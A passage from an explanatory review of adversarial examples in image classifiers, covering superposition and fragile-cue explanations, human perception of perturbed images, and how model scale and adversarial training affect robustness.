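A network can also compress its classes without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained 384-dimensional transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

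Part of this result follows from the geometry. With only two dimensions, any movement towards the target class has to change most of the other scores as well. The correlations describe what a successful attack looks like, but not why the network is so easy to attack. The accuracy figures for the CIFAR-10 transformers address that more directly:

| Dimensions for ten classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
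| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy under PGD, limit 2/255 (%) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy under noise, blur and similar damage (%) | 50.2 | 66.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |

Cutting the overlap by four-fifths barely improved accuracy under attack. PGD removed about 80% of the correct answers from the network with the most overlap and about 85% from the network with the least. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The figures also show that overlap between class directions in the last layer doesn't explain most of it. Features in earlier layers may still interfere with one another, since the narrow layer does not control how those layers store them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to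 cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

The shared arrangement of classes may also be less common in highly accurate models. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were spaced about equally, in an order that varied from run to run. The researchers suggest that the less accurate networks had similar arrangements because they confused the same classes.

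Stevinson and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with sparse autoencoders that had 49,152 features. They attacked 10,000 images that the model had labelled correctly and replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the model still got 98% to 99% of the attacked images wrong, so the reconstructions preserved what caused the errors. At layer 11, reconstruction restored the correct label for 11% of the attacked images but caused errors on 14% of the clean ones. Random noise alone left accuracy at 98%.

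The researchers then compared how many features were active in clean, attacked and noisy images, how strongly they were active, and how much the sets of active features overlapped. These comparisons can show that an attack changes the features' activity, but not whether interference between features caused the change.

### Adversarial training can increase the number of features

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training sometimes increases it.

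They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they computed the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature takes 97% and the others take 1% each, F is about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as F divided by the number of neurons. When this ratio is above 1, the layer holds more effective features than it could store without overlap.

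In networks trained to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits or clothing, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Single-hidden-layer networks with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features and late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gains disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

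Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features as it becomes more robust, while one without spare capacity loses some. This could reconcile their findings with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes may leave a network of that size little spare capacity. But the two studies also used different measures, and nobody can yet check either against the true number of features in a large network.

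More features also don't have to mean more interference. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 100 to 200 effective features and still keep them all at right angles. The measure counts features but not how much they overlap, and its result depends on how the researchers train the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence against a simple rule that robust networks have fewer features, but they don't show that overlapping features are harmless.

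### Are the neurons cleaner than superposition implies?

Two publications from late 2026 question how much superposition there is. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, the image classifier whose early layers he had helped to describe. He blamed architectural problems that affected its later layers, and weak tools for studying them. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

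Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as a single "car" neuron in place of several for different kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis instead pack more features into each unit when they have fewer units.

Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how one counts weak activations and related meanings.

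Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied only language models. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, similarly found that a language model's computations can be described about as compactly using neurons as using autoencoder features.

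For image classifiers, the objection rests mainly on Cammarata's work with InceptionV1, but there is contrary evidence from the same network. Using autoencoders, Gorton found curve detectors in its early layers that no single neuron showed, and separated some neurons with mixed responses into simpler features. Lewis, who wrote the 2025 paper with Gorton, also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, so the researchers are not strictly divided into two sides.

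Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, features could still interfere with one another. A standard ViT-B has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, and they all add their outputs to the same vectors of 768 numbers, so their 36,864 output directions cannot all be at right angles. Chan (2024) points out in *Superposition is not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity* that a neuron can also have several meanings without superposition, so whether neurons have single meanings is a separate question from whether features overlap.

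A network's behaviour on ordinary inputs is also weak evidence about its worst case. It may almost never confuse two concepts in normal use because the combinations of features that would confuse it don't occur there, but optimising a perturbation searches for exactly those combinations. Cammarata's improved networks would help test whether superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. If it is, and these networks have little of it, they should withstand PGD much better than the original InceptionV1 does.

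### Do the two explanations compete?

A network can learn fragile cues from its training images and also store what it learns in superposition, but either can cause errors without the other. The cat-and-dog classifier computes a single sum, so nothing can overlap, yet it still fails. Stevinson and colleagues' toy network fails even though every number it receives is genuine evidence for its class, and it stops failing when it has enough dimensions.

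The relabelling experiment fits both accounts. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on clean images, so a new network can learn from them. Stevinson and colleagues' formula shows how this could happen. If all class directions have length 1 and the source and target overlap by 0.5, the perturbation raises the target's own inputs in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This number is positive whenever the two directions differ, so the perturbation always contains some real evidence for the new label, alongside changes to unrelated classes. A second network could learn from that evidence even if it arranged its own features differently.

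The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the data and on which perturbations are allowed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps. If they are right, giving a network more room for its features should make some of them robust without any change to the data. This worked in the toy network, but more room in the last layer did not help the CIFAR-10 transformers, which favours either fragile cues or interference in earlier layers as the cause of the errors.

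Fragile cues are currently the better-supported explanation for the errors of ordinary image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues used real photographs and standard networks, and their main result would be very hard to explain if the perturbations contained no useful information. Nakkiran's perturbations show that fragile cues don't explain every error, and interference between overlapping features is a plausible cause of the rest.

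### Gratings and masks that nobody tuned to the network

Both explanations are about perturbations chosen to be as harmful as possible. In the cat-and-dog example, lowering all 10,000 measurements by 0.04 moves the sum by 400. A pattern of the same strength whose signs are unrelated to the classifier typically moves it by 4. An unrelated pattern would have to be about 50 times as strong to move the sum by 200, which is enough to bring the average cat to the boundary between cat and dog.

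A sine wave can mislead a network more than an unrelated pattern would, because convolutional filters amplify some waves far more than random noise, and many networks use fine detail that people ignore. If a grating strongly activates the same filters that detect the fragile cues, it can mask those cues without any tuning. This claim is looser than the one Ilyas and colleagues tested, but their relabelled images could be used to test it. A network trained on those images has to rely on fragile cues. If gratings work by disturbing those cues, this network should lose a larger share of its accuracy under a grating than an ordinary network does.

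Superposition could also make an untuned pattern harmful. Suppose a pattern changes 100 features by 0.05 each, and their overlaps with any other feature are 0.1 in size but random in sign. The typical false signal is 0.05. Among 10,000 other features, the largest false signal would be about 0.19 by chance, and tripling the pattern's strength would raise it to about 0.58. That is more than the 0.5 in the earlier attack example, although here the affected feature is random.

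The available measurements give this idea little support. In Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformers, accuracy under noise, blur and similar damage was about 87% of clean accuracy at both the highest and lowest levels of overlap. More interference in the last layer did not make untuned damage more harmful. The tests did not include gratings or masks, and they do not show whether interference in earlier layers matters.

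Overlay masks are the hardest to explain through fragile cues. A half-transparent mask halves the contrast of the whole object, including its faint cues, but Zimmerli and colleagues' contrast test suggests that lower contrast alone does little harm. Most of the damage seems to come from the mask's pattern, whose bold edges are easy for people to see. No change of 4 brightness levels would remove these edges, so they are robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but the network wrongly uses them as evidence about the object.

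Interference might still add to that mistake. A wire mesh feature with a strength of 5 and an overlap of 0.1 with some class would add 0.5 to that class's score, as much as the 100 coordinated changes in the earlier example. The wrong labels could help distinguish the two causes. If the error comes only from classifying the mask as an object, the wrong labels should mostly be classes that contain such patterns, such as fences and window screens. If interference matters, they should also include classes that look nothing like the mask, and suppressing the mesh feature should lower the scores of those classes too.

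## Are people affected by the same perturbations?

Optimised perturbations affect people, but those computed against ordinary classifiers affect people far less than they affect other networks. Given enough time, people still name the original object and show only a slight bias towards the class the perturbation was designed to produce. Perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks affect people much more, and when they are large enough, most people name a different animal.

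### Brief glimpses

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, but a perturbation that misleads many networks at once is more likely to mislead a network it was not computed for, and perhaps also a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues therefore optimised each perturbation against ten convolutional networks together (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does.

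Thirty-eight people sorted photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage by pressing one of two buttons. They saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns of 20 milliseconds each. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 of 255 levels, eight times the common limit of 4, so people could see them. For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture.

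Two networks that were not used to compute the perturbations gave the intended wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time. The upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers. The effect on people was much smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the aligned perturbation than with the upside-down one (95% confidence interval).

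The perturbations also biased people towards the intended class, rather than only making the pictures harder to see. In another test, Elsayed and colleagues removed the correct answer from the options. They might perturb an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask people whether it was a cat or a dog. With a limit of 40 levels, people chose the intended class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. The bias was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

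Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people only when time is limited, and suggested that recurrent processing in the brain might explain why. Later evidence makes this less certain. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell perturbed cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with the control. That gap is within the range found for brief viewing. Such strong perturbations may have covered details that people needed, which extra time would not restore.

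### Which picture looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by using weaker perturbations, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They showed two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as the viewer wanted, and asked which looked more like a certain class. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. The table uses "cat" as the example, and the last column averages over all the classes and limits.

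| Photograph | First version | Second version | People who chose the first version as more cat-like (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | Perturbed to look less like a cat | 53–55% |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

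In the experiment with cat photographs, one version might have looked more like a cat only because the perturbation sharpened it. The mirrored perturbation is a better control, but it distorted the picture less visibly than the aligned one. Comparing "cat" with "truck" deals with both problems. People saw the same kind of pair in both blocks of trials, but were asked "which is more cat-like?" in one and "which is more truck-like?" in the other. Someone who always chose the sharper or more distorted version would make the same choice for both questions, but people's choices tended to change with the question.

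Even a limit of 2 levels had a measurable effect on people. In the cat-and-truck type of experiment, they chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People would reach 52% if the perturbation decided 4 of every 100 choices and they guessed the other 96. The equivalent figure for the network is about 71 of every 100.

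### Why a bias is not a mistake about the object

Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives a viewer evidence of strength 8 for "omelette" and 1 for "cat", and a perturbation raises the evidence for "cat" to 1.1. When the viewer has to pick the more cat-like of two omelettes, this small difference can decide the choice, because both pictures look equally like omelettes. But a viewer asked what the picture shows will still say "omelette", because 8 is much more than 1.1. An ordinary classifier makes an error only when the evidence for the wrong class exceeds the evidence for the right one, which requires a far larger change.

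The experiments fit this description. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed pictures, even at 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people in the paired experiments typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

Networks predict the average direction of people's bias much better than they predict which pictures will produce it. Across individual images, the correlation between people's bias and that of a separate network was only 0.13 to 0.29, depending on the experiment.

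Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network and a self-attention network with nearly equal accuracy. Both types biased people relative to a control, by 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points, with no reliable difference between them. When people had to choose between the two types, they more often judged the self-attention network's image to be closer to the target class. That network's perturbations contained more edges, which tended to follow edges in the photograph. Because perturbations from two very different architectures influenced people, Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up, rather than to similarity between a network's wiring and the brain's.

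### Guessing how a machine labels nonsense

Other experiments used "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but which a network confidently labels as objects. These images can show whether people see anything that would justify the network's label, although they aren't perturbations in the sense used so far because they have no correct label to preserve.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label. Some pictures were fooling images, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading textures. When the images resembled television static, people saw eight at once and chose the one that best matched a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins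 as a guide.

Zhou and Firestone reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with it on average. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Task | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
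|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Fooling image: machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Fooling image: 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Static: eight images | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photograph with a noisy corner: two labels | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Textured 3D object: two labels | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

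With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the machine once on average. People with two or more matches counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. In the static task, about 46% of random guessers would pass by the same rule, compared with the 81% of participants who did. But the average participant matched only 2.3 of the eight static images, where guessing would match one.

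In Zhou and Firestone's 48-label task, agreement with the machine averaged about 10% whether people were asked to guess the machine's label or asked "What is this?" So the agreement does not depend on people trying to think like a machine. But none of the 335 people who did either version agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

### Other answers and other images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. One fooling image, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other labels are random ones such as "penguin" and "computer keyboard", but much harder when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", because those objects can all have a similar orange shape.

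The researchers tested this with ten of the fooling images and four possible answers for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other answers were random, but only 28.5% when those answers shared a visible feature with the image. Guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its label from 1,000 classes with more than 99% confidence. The researchers picked the similar-looking answers by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% isn't a natural rate of agreement either. But the gap shows that people could tell from the images roughly what kind of thing to look for, though not which object it was.

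The choice of image mattered just as much. Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group which of five fooling images looked most and least like each of the same ten classes. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images chosen as most like the class and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. If the network had learned a class the way people do, both images should have contained something people could recognize.

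A third experiment compared fooling images made for networks trained on ImageNet and on handwritten digits. Agreement between people and the networks was about 26% for the ImageNet images and close to the chance level of 10% for the digit images. In a fourth experiment, the researchers made new static-like images for AlexNet and ResNet-18. People matched them to labels no better than chance overall, and did not do reliably better on any single image. This conflicts with Zhou and Firestone's result for static images, but their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, and several had a faint object-like shape near the centre that people could find if they looked closely.

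The last experiment used 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. If networks agree because an image contains a real sign of the class, people should do better on such images. They still did well when the other answer choices were random, but fell below chance when those choices were competing labels. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, compared with about 10% for a network and a person.

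The original finding holds in part. People can see some of the features that lead networks to their labels, and a few fooling images do look like the objects, such as the one labelled "chainlink fence", which most people would recognize. But the stronger claim that people can generally decipher such images does not hold. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* itself distinguishes looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one, but a classifier has to give its best-matching label either way.

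### Shapes hidden in the noise

A single optimised perturbation usually looks like random speckle when viewed alone with its contrast increased. Menn, Feng and colleagues found recognisable shapes by averaging many perturbations of the same photograph (*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, 2023). They used 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, giving 2,700 perturbations per photograph. Averaging cancels the speckle that differs from network to network and leaves what the networks have in common.

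The researchers did this for 200 photographs in 20 classes. They divided the averaged perturbations into four sets, and twelve people labelled each set without seeing the original photographs. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest score in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. People identified the class of the original object, such as a shark in a perturbation computed from a photograph of a shark, not the wrong class that the network would output.

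Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. The perturbation contains the object's own features with their signs reversed, so adding it subtracts those features from the picture. Suppose a network looks for stripes by adding the first and third pixels in a row and subtracting the second and fourth:

| | Pixels | Stripe score |
|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes | 105, 95, 105, 95 | 20 |
| After adding −5, 5, −5, 5 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
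| Bold stripes | 150, 50, 150, 50 | 200 |
| After adding −5, 5, −5, 5 | 145, 55, 145, 55 | 180 |

The perturbation erases the faint stripes and barely weakens the bold ones. Someone who recognizes the object by its bold outlines would hardly notice, but a network that relies on faint texture would lose the information it uses. Masking could therefore work even though Zimmerli and colleagues found that changing the contrast of a whole photograph does little harm. Lower contrast weakens every feature by the same proportion and leaves the faint stripes in place.

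The averaged perturbations, which changed each colour value by about 5 levels, cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that random noise of the same size made almost no difference. To find out where the harm came from, the researchers then tested the parts of each perturbation inside and outside the object's outline separately. The inside part lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, and the outside part to between 61% and 69%, although the background covered more of the picture.

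This shows that changes to the object matter more than changes to the background, as most explanations would predict. It does not show that the recognisable shape causes the errors, because the part inside the outline also contains finer patterns that people cannot interpret. Perturbations from a single network suggest that a clear shape may not be necessary. Those computed against one ResNet-50, which was also one of the four test networks, reduced average accuracy across the four to 63.3%. The four networks' losses added up to 74 percentage points, about what we would expect if the perturbations destroyed that ResNet-50's accuracy and did not affect the others. Yet VGG-16 identified the original objects from these perturbations no better than chance, compared with 56% accuracy on the averaged ones.

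Averaging perturbations made against many networks therefore reveals what they have in common and removes what is specific to one network. The shared part is probably what transfers between networks, and it may also have produced the small biases in people. But Menn and colleagues showed people the perturbations alone and with enhanced contrast, so they measured whether people could interpret them, not whether a perturbation of normal strength affects how people see a photograph.

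Menn and colleagues also describe a generation effect, in which a perturbation aimed at a particular class adds features of that class. When perturbations from "hen" to "cock" were averaged across networks, they enlarged and reddened the bird's crest. The effect works best between similar classes. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so different networks add different features, and these cancel in the average.

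### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations from an adversarially trained network have similar features without any averaging. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether these perturbations also change what people report, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. In the study, 119 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

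Instead of capping each colour value, the researchers limited the overall size of the change:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Here δᵢ is the change to one of the picture's 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. The largest perturbations in the main tests had a size of 30, or a typical change of about 20 out of 255 levels per value. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognizing objects.

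At size 30, the best robust network's perturbations led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a real photograph from the target category. Results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

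The robust network's changes hardly count as perturbations, since people no longer name the original animal in about nine in ten answers. They efficiently turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another, and people who report the second animal are not clearly wrong. The result is surprising because the changes are much smaller than the difference between two photographs, but it does not show that people misread pictures that still plainly show the original object.

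Later work supports the difference between robust and ordinary networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people could identify the images that most strongly activated a robust network's class units, but did relatively poorly with those from an ordinary network. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to choose and enhance pictures for people learning unfamiliar categories. In later tests, their accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people who learned without this help.

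*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) measured how perturbed images affect small groups of neurons in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that helps recognize objects. After recording the neurons' responses, the researchers fitted a network to them overnight and used it to make perturbations designed to excite one recording site without affecting its neighbours. The next day, in one example with seven sites, activity at three targeted sites rose beyond its natural range, while the other sites changed little. The perturbations were nearly invisible. The monkeys did not have to identify anything, so the experiment doesn't show that they saw a different object.

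The same network predicted that no fixed pattern, added to every photograph, would reliably push the neurons in a chosen direction. Each photograph needed its own perturbation. The researchers did not test this prediction in monkeys, but if it holds, the brain may be less vulnerable to such universal perturbations than ordinary classifiers are.

There is less direct evidence for human brains. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used models of the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Only the robust models, not the standard ones, produced meaningful perturbations, and it is still unknown how such perturbations affect the brain areas themselves.

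People also differ from one another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) made ambiguous images, such as ones between a bird and a monkey, and adjusted a model to each person's earlier answers. The researchers then used the adjusted model to choose images to push that person towards a particular category. Adjusting the model to the whole group improved its predictions by about 4%, and adjusting it to individuals added only about 2%, so most of what it could predict was common to everyone.

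### A difference of kind or of degree?

Ordinary networks seem to give great weight to cues that people hardly use, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile cues would predict. If people were only less sensitive than the networks, a stronger dose of the same perturbation should eventually have the same effect on them. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues tested perturbations up to size 30, computed against a single ordinary network. A tiny fraction of that size changed the network's answers, but even the full size barely affected people. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations were stronger still and computed against ten networks, yet they raised people's error rate by less than 10 percentage points.

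People chose the predicted picture slightly more often than chance even when the perturbations were limited to 2 levels. Some of the cues that sway ordinary networks must therefore influence people too, but too weakly to change what they see.

The difference between people and robust networks looks more like one of degree. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a robust ResNet50's. But this holds only for perturbations found using a robust network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks still classify many other images differently from people.

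All of these comparisons probably underestimate how vulnerable people are. An attacker can follow a network's gradient exactly, but has only an imperfect model of a person's brain. A better model might find smaller changes that affect people more, but it would have to be much better to close the gap between people and ordinary networks. Ordinary networks often fail at a limit of 4 levels, while people shown single pictures at 16 levels still named nearly all of them correctly.

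## Does making a model more robust make it see as people do?

More robust models are closer to people in some respects, but they still classify many pictures differently than people do. Larger models handle visible changes better, yet small optimised perturbations still make multimodal models tested in 2026 describe the wrong object. Adversarial training makes a network's representations more recognisable to people. But when robust classifiers disagree about a picture, other people's answers predict a person's answer better than any classifier tested so far does.

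### Larger models resist visible changes better

The overlay tests by Zimmerli and colleagues belong to a larger comparison of 36 models. The models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers tested six kinds of visible change: random shifts in colour and brightness, circle masks, polygon masks, cut-out objects on new backgrounds, ordinary damage such as noise and blur, and artistic versions of the objects. They averaged each model's attack success rate (ASR) over the six kinds, then fitted one formula for the number of training images and another for the number of parameters:

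ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(images)

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

The logarithm rises by 1 with every tenfold increase, so a tenfold increase in images is associated with an ASR about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with an ASR about 13 points lower.

Each formula ignores the other quantity, although larger models usually learn from larger datasets. The correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. A formula that includes both gives a different picture:

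ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

In the joint formula, which includes model size, the drop in ASR from a tenfold larger dataset shrinks from 3.16 points to 0.46. Among these 36 models, a tenfold larger dataset goes with about 1.65 times as many parameters, and according to the joint formula, that extra size alone lowers the ASR by about 2.7 points. Over the whole range of datasets, the first formula predicts a fall from 36% to 23%, but data accounts for only 2 points of that fall in the joint formula.

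Training data may still be important. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those with more training images were almost always more robust. The formulas include the number of training images but not their quality, and the researchers compared finished models that differ in many other ways. The parameter counts for image-text models also include the text encoder, which overstates the size of the part that processes images.

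DINOv2-G had the lowest average attack success rate, 10.3%. It has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The joint formula predicts a rate of about 20% for such a model, about twice the actual rate, so something other than size must account for the difference. Two SigLIP models nearly matched DINOv2-G, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. Extra training on overlays also made the ResNet50 more resistant without making it larger.

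Under the size formula, the attack success rate would fall to zero at about 35 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the largest model in the study. The trend has to flatten before the rate becomes negative, but the data do not show where.

### Small perturbations still mislead multimodal models

Zimmerli and colleagues did not use gradients to make these changes, so their formulas may not apply to optimised perturbations. More recently, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, 2026) tried to make two Qwen image-text models describe a different object from the one in the picture. They counted a complete replacement only if the model named the false object as the main one, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real object was there.

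| Limit per colour value | Qwen3-VL: confirms false object (%) | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms false object (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 6.8 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 38.2 | 79.5 | 33.0 |
| 8/255 | 98.3 | 64.4 | 96.4 | 66.1 |

On video, perturbations limited to a single brightness level were enough to make Qwen3-VL completely replace the original scene with the target scene in 35.9% of cases. In many answers, the model blended the two scenes. For example, when a photograph of a dog was perturbed to make the model see a cat, it described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original photograph.

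Zhang and colleagues had full access to both models. They did not test whether the perturbations work on other models or survive image compression, so the results provide little evidence about how easily someone could attack a closed commercial system. The results still show that training on huge collections of images and text has not removed the weakness.

### What adversarial training has achieved

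The public ranking RobustBench tracks the progress of adversarial training. It measures robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ranked models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark and the best accuracy of any ordinary model.

| Benchmark and limit | Best ordinary model, clean images (%) | Most robust model, clean images (%) | Most robust model, under attack (%) |
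|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

Robustness has improved substantially since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy under attack. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so an unlisted model may do better.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary models, partly because the latter have stronger architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were still less accurate by an average of about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet.

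### Some perturbed images mislead people too

A score of 75% seems to leave a large gap between the best CIFAR-10 model and people. Part of that gap comes from the test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted their loss with formulas that, for images of perfect quality, reduce to

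L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. This remaining loss corresponds to an accuracy limit near 90%. Approaching that limit would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

To investigate the cause of this ceiling, the researchers examined the errors of their best network. Under attack, it classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the team labelled those 2,629 perturbed images and averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

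By the researchers' criteria, 727 of the images were no longer recognisable as their original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (three people and GPT-4) named that class, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object. The invalid images are therefore not perturbations in the sense used so far. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

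The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions, so they got roughly one in nine of those wrong without any perturbation, because some of these tiny pictures are hard. Also, the human estimate is for perturbations computed against a network with 74% robust accuracy, while the ceiling is for a hypothetical network with unlimited data and size. Perturbations computed against that network would be different.

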